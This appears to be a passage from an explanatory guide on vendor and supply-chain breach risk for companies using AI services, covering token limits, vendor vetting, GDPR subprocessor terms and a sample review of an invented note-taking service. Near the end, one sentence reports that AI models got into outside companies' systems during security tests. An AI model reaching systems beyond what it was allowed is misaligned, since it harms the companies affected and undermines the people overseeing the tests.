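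Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20 to 31 percent, leaving aside employee errors and misuse. Verizon counts most of these as third-party breaches, so they could account for more than half of the 18-point rise. The figures for individual industries in Verizon's summary follow the same pattern:

| Industry | Involved a third party | Began with a software flaw |
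|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 61% | 38% |
| Education | 40% | 34% |
| Finance and insurance | 34% | 22% |
| Healthcare | 32% | 20% |

Judging by the table, the third-party figure seems to depend heavily on how many companies ran software with known or newly discovered flaws. Limits on vendors' tokens would do little against attacks that exploit those flaws. However, four industries are too few to prove much, and Verizon cautions that differences in reporting rules affect such comparisons.

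The definition may also have widened. In 2026 Verizon explicitly included thefts that used a customer's stolen login at a vendor, as happened with Snowflake, but its 2024 description did not mention them. The effect was probably small, since Snowflake's 165 victims would make up little more than 1 percent of the breaches in the 2025 report.

Finally, Verizon examined about 12,000 breaches for the 2025 edition and more than 22,000 for the 2026 edition. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) included only a sample of the available ransomware cases so that they wouldn't swamp the rest. For 2026, Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large public extortion and spying campaigns. A single vendor breach can produce hundreds of victims in such a campaign, so collecting them all could raise the third-party share even if attackers targeted vendors no more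 often.

### Eight limits and where they mattered

Fernhill has little control over how well its vendors protect themselves. The technical limits it can set mostly reduce what a thief gains from a break-in.

| Limit | Incident | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Context.ai and Vercel | Missing: an employee had allowed everything |
| Short token life | LiteLLM | Missing: the publishing credential was long-lived |
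| Network restriction | Salesloft Drift at Okta | Worked |
| Sending less data | Mixpanel and OpenAI | Missing: the records included names and emails |
| Removing secrets from text | Fireworks and Cursor | Failed: some credentials remained |
| Encryption | Vercel | Failed for ordinary variables |
| Alerts on unusual exports | Fireworks and Uber | Failed: no alert went off |
| Fast revocation | Salesloft Drift at Zscaler | Missing: an unused token stayed active |

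### Limits on tokens and keys

To narrow a token's scope, Fernhill has to work out what the vendor does and permit only that. Its chat agent needs to save new conversations and look up contacts, but it probably doesn't need three years of old support cases. This work takes the time of someone who understands both products, and a missing permission may go unnoticed until a feature stops working. Verizon's analysts say cloud services have so many settings that judging which permissions are excessive is almost impossible under normal time pressure. In their data on vendors' cloud accounts, only 31 percent of organizations had fully fixed their weak passwords and excessive permissions.

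A scope also limits what a key can do more easily than it limits what is in the data the key can read. The key Cursor gave Fireworks was read-only, but the traces it gave access to contained other credentials.

Short-lived tokens help because owners are slow to replace leaked secrets. Verizon found in 2025 that the median time to deal with a secret discovered in a GitHub repository was 94 days. If all those secrets had expired 30 days after creation, at least half would have stopped working before anyone fixed the leak. But Fernhill's programs must then renew their credentials automatically, and if a renewal fails at night, the service stops. Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who finishes within minutes, as the Drift attacker did at Cloudflare.

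David recommends a network restriction, like the one that stopped the Drift attacker at Okta, on every key a company gives to a vendor. The restriction requires the vendor to keep its addresses stable and warn customers before changing them, and a forgotten update can cut off a legitimate connection. It also doesn't stop an intruder working from inside the vendor's own systems.

### Limits on what the vendor holds

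Of these limits, reducing the data a vendor holds is the only one that still works when the vendor loses all of it. A company can leave out fields, as OpenAI could have done with the names and emails it sent to Mixpanel, or have old records deleted. If a vendor kept Fernhill's chats for one month instead of two years, a thief would find roughly 1/24 as many, but Fernhill could no longer use the older chats as training examples or check them when a customer complained. Removing names also works poorly on free text such as Notion's chat transcripts.

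Software that removes secrets from text before saving it costs little to run, but a filter that removes too much may delete a line an engineer needs to fix a fault. The software can also miss ordinary passwords, and text can reach storage by a route it doesn't cover.

IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) describes such a flaw in the SDKs for LangSmith, a service that stores traces of AI programs. A developer could turn on a setting meant to hide the model's answers. But many AI products display an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and the SDKs recorded each piece without applying the setting. A company could therefore have turned on the setting and still sent readable answers to LangSmith. Owen could catch a fault like this by putting a fake password into a test conversation, then searching for it in everything the vendor has stored.

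Encryption often doesn't protect data from an intruder inside a service that can decrypt it, as with Vercel's ordinary variables. Fernhill could keep the only key itself, but then the vendor couldn't search or analyze the data. That works for a backup, as long as Fernhill doesn't lose the key, but not for an ordinary inference provider, which has to read the plumber's letter to answer a question about it.

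Some vendors avoid holding customer data by letting customers run the software themselves. Context.ai's *Security Update* says that its current product runs on customers' own systems, including some with no internet connection. The customer then has to maintain the software and check its updates. On a machine with internet access, a malicious update could still send out the customer's secrets, as a LiteLLM update did.

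### Noticing a theft and cutting off access

An alert on unusual exports compares what a vendor is reading with what it normally reads. Suppose Fernhill's chat agent reads about 300 CRM records a day, and Owen sets an alert for more than 1,000 in an hour. If a thief copies 100,000 records in three minutes, the alert will probably reach Owen after the thief has finished.

If the CRM blocked requests above 1,000 records an hour, the same theft would take 100 hours, and Owen would have about four days to respond to the alert. But a patient thief could stay just below the limit. Verizon reported in 2025 that intruders remained undetected for a median of 24 days, excluding cases that the attackers announced themselves. At 1,000 records an hour, a thief could copy 576,000 records in that time.

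Fernhill would therefore need a second alert for an unusual weekly total. Someone also has to investigate each alert, and a vendor's legitimate yearly export can look just like a theft. If Owen receives five false alarms a week, he may stop reading the alerts.

Fast revocation limits how long a stolen credential works. To revoke credentials quickly, Fernhill needs a list of every credential it has issued, where each one is stored and which features will stop when Owen cancels it. Fernhill can also revoke some credentials before a breach. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from CIS, a nonprofit that publishes security standards, recommends removing inactive accounts. The same advice would have applied to Zscaler's unused Drift token.

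The main drawback of cancelling keys after a breach is that it interrupts service, which a company may not be willing to impose on its customers. AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) describes how the company, which runs an AI gateway, responded to the Vercel breach. Within two days, it had replaced its own internal secrets. It left customers' API keys working and recommended that customers replace them. Cancelling all of those keys would have been safer, but it would have broken every program that used one.

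David advises companies to practice cutting off a vendor quickly. Fernhill could try this by disconnecting its chat agent early on a Sunday morning, when few accountants are likely to need help. If an unrelated feature also stops working, Owen will have found a connection missing from his list.

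## How companies vet AI vendors and their subprocessors

Most of those technical limits are easier to set before a company connects a vendor, so it helps to review the vendor first. A full review has six steps. The company lists the data and credentials the vendor would get, ranks the vendor by the harm a breach could do, collects evidence about its security, agrees on contract terms, and watches for changes. When the contract ends, the company cuts off access and confirms that the vendor has deleted the data.

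NIST's Cybersecurity Framework recommends much the same sequence. US federal agencies must use the framework, but private companies follow it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

### Ranking comes before questions

Reviews take time, so a company needs to decide which vendors to review at length. In *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), a study of how universities buy education software, several participants recommended assessing each tool's risk early and adjusting the review to match. One of them lacked the security staff to "check every single statement that every single vendor makes".

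A vendor's price is a poor guide to its rank. An AI slide-making tool that costs $10 a month and can open every company file deserves a closer look than a $50,000 website redesign. Companies can also rank only the vendors that somebody reports. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so an ordinary purchasing review would have missed it. The list in the first step should therefore include the apps that employees have already connected.

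### What each kind of evidence covers

| Evidence | Who produces it | What a buyer learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | An outside auditor | Whether the vendor's chosen controls worked over several months | Systems outside the agreed scope, and often the vendor's own suppliers |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | That the vendor has an organized way of managing security risks | Test results for individual controls |
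| ISO 42001 certificate | A certification body | That the vendor has an organized way of managing the risks of its AI | Most of what matters for theft |
| Penetration test | Hired specialists | Which flaws they found in the time they had | Flaws they missed and systems they didn't test |
| Questionnaire | The vendor | What the vendor claims | Whether the claims are true |

A SOC 2 report is the most informative of these, if the buyer reads it. For example, if a vendor promises to remove departing employees' access within a day, the auditor for a Type I report checks whether that rule exists and makes sense on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor might check 25 departures from the past year. If three of those people kept their access for a week, the report lists an exception. The vendor can still get a favorable opinion overall, so a buyer who asks only whether the vendor "has SOC 2"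 won't learn about the exception.

The vendor also chooses which systems the auditor examines. An accurate report on a login company's main product might not cover an internal sales tool like the one that exposed WorkOS's records.

Certificates give buyers even less information about individual systems. A buyer can ask a vendor with ISO 27001 certification for its statement of applicability, which lists the standard's 93 controls and which of them the vendor uses. ISO 42001 covers matters such as how an AI system could affect people, so a certified vendor could still store OAuth tokens carelessly. Anthropic holds both certificates and a SOC 2 Type II report, according to StackPosture (2026), a site that tracks vendors' security documents.

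Penetration testers can find mistakes that auditors don't look for, but Paradox.ai's testers missed the flaw that exposed McDonald's applicants' data. The buyer should ask which systems the testers attacked and whether the vendor fixed the flaws they found.

Security questionnaires take much more work to answer than to send. One that universities commonly use has 300 questions. The Danish software firms in *No Silver Bullet* (2025) described spending considerable effort on customers' questionnaires that were similar but never quite the same, though they also said the questions can help a firm find weaknesses in its own security. Audits cost them more, and one participant complained that the firm couldn't use its audit in marketing because it had paid the auditor. Vendors also pay for their SOC 2 reports, so customers have reason to read the exceptions as well as the auditor's opinion.

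### Whether any of this predicts breaches

Salesloft passed Zscaler's vendor questionnaire, but Zscaler was still a victim of the Drift theft. One case can't show whether questionnaires work in general, and good statistical evidence on them is scarce. *Risky Business* (2019) says that questionnaires and audits usually produce a "rough, qualitative snapshot of risk".

There is better evidence on outside security ratings, which work somewhat like credit scores. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* explains how a rating company builds one. The rating company maps the internet addresses a vendor owns, looks for visible problems such as outdated software, and turns them into a score, without needing the vendor to answer any questions.

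The insurance broker Marsh McLennan tested the scores of one rating company, Bitsight. Its *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* covers 12,000 organizations that had bought cyber insurance through the broker. For each year from 2018 to 2021, its analysts compared each organization's score at the start of the year with any attacks it reported to its insurer that year. Incidents occurred at a rate of 2.35 per 100 organizations a year.

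| Bitsight score | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

Bitsight supplied the scores but had no access to the insurance data, which makes the result more credible. How quickly a company fixed known software flaws predicted incidents better than its overall score did. Company size might explain part of the link between scores and incidents, since a large company has more machines for a rating company to find fault with and for attackers to try.

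Even a bad score only weakly predicts whether a particular vendor will be attacked. The top band's rate of reported attacks can't have exceeded the average of 2.35 per 100 organizations, so at most about 11 per 100 of the worst-rated organizations reported an attack in a year.

Other studies add reasons for caution. *Risky Business* also found a statistical link between outside measurements and security problems, but it measured botnet infections (computers that criminals secretly control), not stolen customer data. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (2021) compared several rating methods on the same organization and found that the scores did not fully agree. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) warns that companies report breaches inconsistently, which weakens any model built on the reports, and that ratings miss much of a company's internal security. For example,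 an outside scan would not normally reveal that a vendor keeps all its customers' OAuth tokens in one place.

Ratings also cover only the chance of a breach. If a bad score meant Fernhill's analytics service was 4.8 times as likely to have a breach, its expected loss would rise from $2,000 to $9,600 a year, far below the chat agent's $40,000. A rating can help Fernhill decide which of 50 vendors to look at first, but Fernhill still has to work out what each one can access.

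### Contract terms and Article 28

When a vendor handles personal data for a customer, Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets some of the contract terms. The UK version is nearly identical. The vendor needs the customer's written authorization before it brings in a subprocessor. The authorization can be specific to one named company or general. If it is general, the vendor must tell the customer about any planned change of subprocessors and give it a chance to object. The vendor must bind each subprocessor to the same data protection obligations, and it remains liable to the customer if the subprocessor fails to meet them.

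The law lets the contract settle what happens after an objection, so a right to object is not a veto. Contracts differ on this point, and the table compares the standard terms for business customers in OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025) and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time to object to a new subprocessor | 30 days | 15 days, then silence counts as consent |
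| If the two sides can't agree | Either may end the affected service, with a refund of prepaid fees | They work together "in good faith", with no further step named |
| Subprocessors' obligations | "Comparable" to OpenAI's | "Substantially as protective" as Anthropic's |
| Notice of a breach | Without undue delay | Without undue delay, and within 48 hours |
| Audits by the customer | At most once a year, at the customer's expense | Usually at most once a year, at the customer's expense |
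| Deletion after the contract ends | If the customer asks, with no deadline | Within 30 days, with exceptions |

The two contracts define a breach differently, so Anthropic's 48-hour promise may not be the better one. OpenAI's definition expressly covers data held by its subprocessors. Anthropic's covers a breach of "Anthropic's security", so it is arguable whether a theft from one of its suppliers counts. Under either contract, the notice period starts only when the AI company learns of the breach. Fireworks took 27 days to tell Notion after finding the first misuse of its credentials, and no promise by Notion could have shortened that delay.

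Anthropic must give notice before a new subprocessor gets access to personal data, but the addendum doesn't require it to wait until the 15 days are over. Customers often have to decide quickly with little information. FreedomPay's *Subprocessor List Update* (2026) told customers that the payment company planned to add Anthropic as a subprocessor on August 3, 2026. They had until August 2 to raise a concern, and FreedomPay would treat silence as acceptance. The notice did include useful details, such as the fact that Anthropic would have read-only access.

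NIST's supply-chain guide, SP 800-161, similarly advises buyers to make their main contractors pass security requirements down to subcontractors. Unlike Article 28, it covers suppliers that handle no personal data, such as software publishers.

Financial firms in the EU have stricter duties. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required them to keep a register of all their contracts with technology suppliers. Each contract must state where the supplier processes data, require the supplier to help after an incident for free or at a price agreed in advance, and let the firm recover its data if the supplier goes bankrupt. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm also needs an exit plan and broad rights to inspect the supplier. The right to one audit a year on the supplier's terms would probably not be enough, so a bank using an AI model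 for these functions may have to negotiate its own contract.

### Reading the subprocessor lists

OpenAI's list of July 9, 2026 gives each supplier's name, purpose, location and the products it serves. The list mainly covers OpenAI's API and business versions of ChatGPT. ConductAtlas' *Scope Limited to Customer Data Under the DPA* points out that it doesn't cover individual ChatGPT users. The July version mentions Plus and Pro users only in connection with web pages they make with ChatGPT Sites. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate list for its advertising tools.

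Anthropic's list is broader because it covers consumer products. ConductAtlas's July 21 copy includes Persona and Yoti, which verify users' identities on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Neither was among the 18 suppliers in StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), captured on June 10.

Some subprocessors apply only to some customers. OpenAI uses WorkOS and Merge only for customers who opt in. Merge connects ChatGPT to other apps. Pylon receives data only from customers with premium support.

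A supplier can also change what it does without a new name appearing on the subprocessor list. OpenAI's April 2025 list showed Microsoft processing data in 16 countries, and by July 2026 the number had risen to 23.

Customers have to sign up to be sure of hearing about changes to a vendor's subprocessor list. OpenAI may announce changes in a blog post or inside the product, and emails only those who have subscribed. Anthropic tells customers to subscribe to the news feed of its Trust Center, where it publishes security documents. Sites such as StackPosture keep dated copies of the lists because vendors tend to overwrite them.

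Neither list names Meta or TikTok, although the studies of trackers found that Meta received titles of ChatGPT conversations and that Claude had settings for forwarding users' activity to advertising services. Leaving them out doesn't necessarily break the rules, because a company can act as controller when it measures its own advertising, and Article 28 doesn't require it to list those recipients. The lists also omit any app that a user connects.

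Subprocessor lists also stop at the first layer of suppliers. Arkose Labs' *Sub-processors* shows that Arkose, which detects fraud for Anthropic, uses Anthropic's models for analytics. It also uses Gainsight, the vendor whose Salesforce tokens an attacker used in 2025. The consulting firm Accenture is on OpenAI's list for customer support and on the list of Google Cloud, another OpenAI supplier, for technical support. A customer can follow these links for a few steps, but the lists rarely show whether a particular customer's data follows the same path.

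### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention arrangement, an AI provider answers a prompt without storing the prompt or the answer. For API customers, this removes three suppliers from OpenAI's list of subprocessors: Snowflake, which stores data for analysis; Confluent, which helps manage infrastructure; and Cinder, which runs the moderation platform. The list has no such exception for the business versions of ChatGPT.

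The arrangement does less than its name suggests. Some features can't work without storage, such as letting the assistant reopen a file next week. Providers may also keep material to comply with the law or investigate abuse, so a buyer has to read the exceptions. The arrangement covers only the provider that agreed to it, so Fernhill's own database and its gateway's logs may still hold the same letter.

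An instruction not to store prompts may not protect them if the provider is breached, because an intruder can copy them as they arrive. Some of the decoy prompts that Dragos planted with inference providers leaked despite such an instruction.

### Watching a vendor, then leaving it

A review goes out of date whenever a vendor adds a supplier or a feature. For example, a support tool that starts summarizing tickets with AI may begin sending them to a new company, and the buyer should then repeat the first step. Once a year, the buyer can also ask for the new SOC 2 report and check whether last year's exceptions still appear.

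When a contract ends, the company should revoke the vendor's tokens first, because a thief can use any that are left active, as happened at Zscaler. Data deletion is harder to confirm because the customer usually has only the vendor's word, and backups may last weeks longer. Anthropic's terms let it keep data that the law requires it to store or that it needs to settle a dispute or combat harmful use. Written confirmation of deletion is still useful because it makes someone at the vendor check and gives the customer something to rely on if the data turns up later.

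### JPMorgan's letter and the replies

Most customers are too small to change a vendor's terms, but JPMorgan Chase, one of the world's largest banks, is an exception. Opet (2025), the bank's security chief, complained in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that software companies were putting new features ahead of security. He wrote that the bank's suppliers had suffered several incidents in three years and that the bank had cut some of them off.

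Opet objected mainly to integrations. He argued that companies once kept outside connections away from their internal systems, but OAuth now lets a vendor's service connect directly to them. His example was an AI calendar assistant with read-only access to company email, which would expose the company's confidential messages to anyone who broke into the vendor. He asked suppliers for continuous evidence that their controls work, instead of annual compliance checks, and urged other buyers to reject these integrations until better ones exist.

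Analysts mostly agreed about the danger but found the remedy vague. In CSO Online's *Chase CISO condemns the security of the industry’s SaaS offerings*, Georgia Cooke of ABI Research called Opet's letter "more of a call to discussion than a call to action". She also disputed that online software was to blame, since an AI vendor needs the customer's data however it delivers its product. Fritz Jean-Louis of Info-Tech Research Group thought Opet had dismissed older defenses too quickly, because separating networks still slows an intruder who has stolen a token. He wanted specific demands, such as short-lived tokens and narrow permissions. An unnamed bank employee told CSO Online that the letter was not a boycott threat.

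At least one supplier used the letter to advertise. In *Securing SaaS in financial services* (2025), the bank-software company Zafin said it already offered what Opet wanted, including encryption that the bank controls.

The most concrete reply came later in 2025, when the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a list of 41 security features that online software should offer its customers. Jonathan Villa of GuidePoint Security, which helped write the list, said in MSSP Alert's *New CSA Framework Aims to Close Gaps in SaaS Security* that SOC 2 and ISO reviews concentrate on the vendor's organization. A buyer also needs to know which security features it can turn on in the product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SSCF v1.0* calls the older methods "necessary but insufficient".

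The Drift thefts supported Opet's warning. They began less than four months after his letter, and one of the tools involved could read email. But his advice to reject such integrations is better suited to a bank that can build its own software than to Fernhill, which would have to give up its chat agent. Jean-Louis's narrower demands are more realistic for a small company, as is checking a product's security features before buying it.

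### AI companies as buyers

After the Mixpanel theft, OpenAI promised wider vendor reviews but gave no criteria or deadline, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviews would catch a similar risk at another vendor. Anthropic commits in its contract to periodic vendor risk assessments, also without describing what a vendor has to do to pass.

In 2026 several labs disclosed that AI models had got into outside companies' systems during security tests. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at three labs involved the same outside testing company. That doesn't establish that the vendor caused them, but a lab reviewing a testing company needs to ask how it protects data and how it keeps test systems off the internet.

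### A review of one AI note-taker

Fernhill's support team wants to use Tarnside, an invented service whose bot joins video calls, records them and writes summaries. Owen does the review.

Tarnside asks for access to everyone's calendar and email, and for a CRM token so that it can file its notes. Owen also considers what people say and show on calls. Last week Ruth shared her screen to report a wrong answer while the plumber's letter was open on it. For calls like that, Tarnside would be a subprocessor of Dunmore's client data.

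A thief at Tarnside could read email and listen to support calls, so Owen ranks Tarnside in the top group and sets aside two days for it.

Tarnside sends a SOC 2 Type II report covering January to June. The auditor found that three of 25 departing employees had kept their access for more than a week. The report excludes Tarnside's suppliers. The penetration test covered the website but not the system that stores customers' tokens. Tarnside said on the questionnaire that it encrypts those tokens, so Owen asks which programs can decrypt them. The server running the public website can, and Tarnside agrees to move decryption to a separate machine.

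Tarnside's sales page advertises zero data retention. Owen asks where a recording goes and learns that the promise covers only the company whose AI model writes the summaries. A transcription company keeps the audio for 30 days, and Tarnside keeps the transcripts until a customer deletes them.

Owen asks for terms requiring Tarnside to delete transcripts automatically after 90 days, give 30 days' notice of new subprocessors, and report any breach within 48 hours, including breaches at its suppliers. Tarnside accepts the first two. It won't promise to report a supplier's breach within 48 hours of the break-in, because it might not know about the breach by then, but it agrees to report it within 48 hours of hearing from the supplier.

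He approves calendar access for the 12 people on the support team and refuses access to email. The CRM token can add notes but can't read old cases. Fernhill then gives its own customers 30 days' notice. Dunmore's manager objects to recording calls about clients' taxes, so Fernhill keeps the bot out of Dunmore's calls, and the support team has to take notes on those calls by hand.

Five months later, Tarnside announces that it is switching to a new transcription company, which keeps audio for a year. Owen objects, and Tarnside keeps using the old one for Fernhill until the contract runs out.

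When Fernhill leaves Tarnside, Owen revokes the calendar and CRM tokens, downloads the notes Fernhill needs and asks Tarnside to delete the rest. Tarnside confirms in writing that it has deleted everything except backups, which will expire in 35 days. Owen then tries a few links to old recordings that he saved before the account closed, and finds that one still plays.
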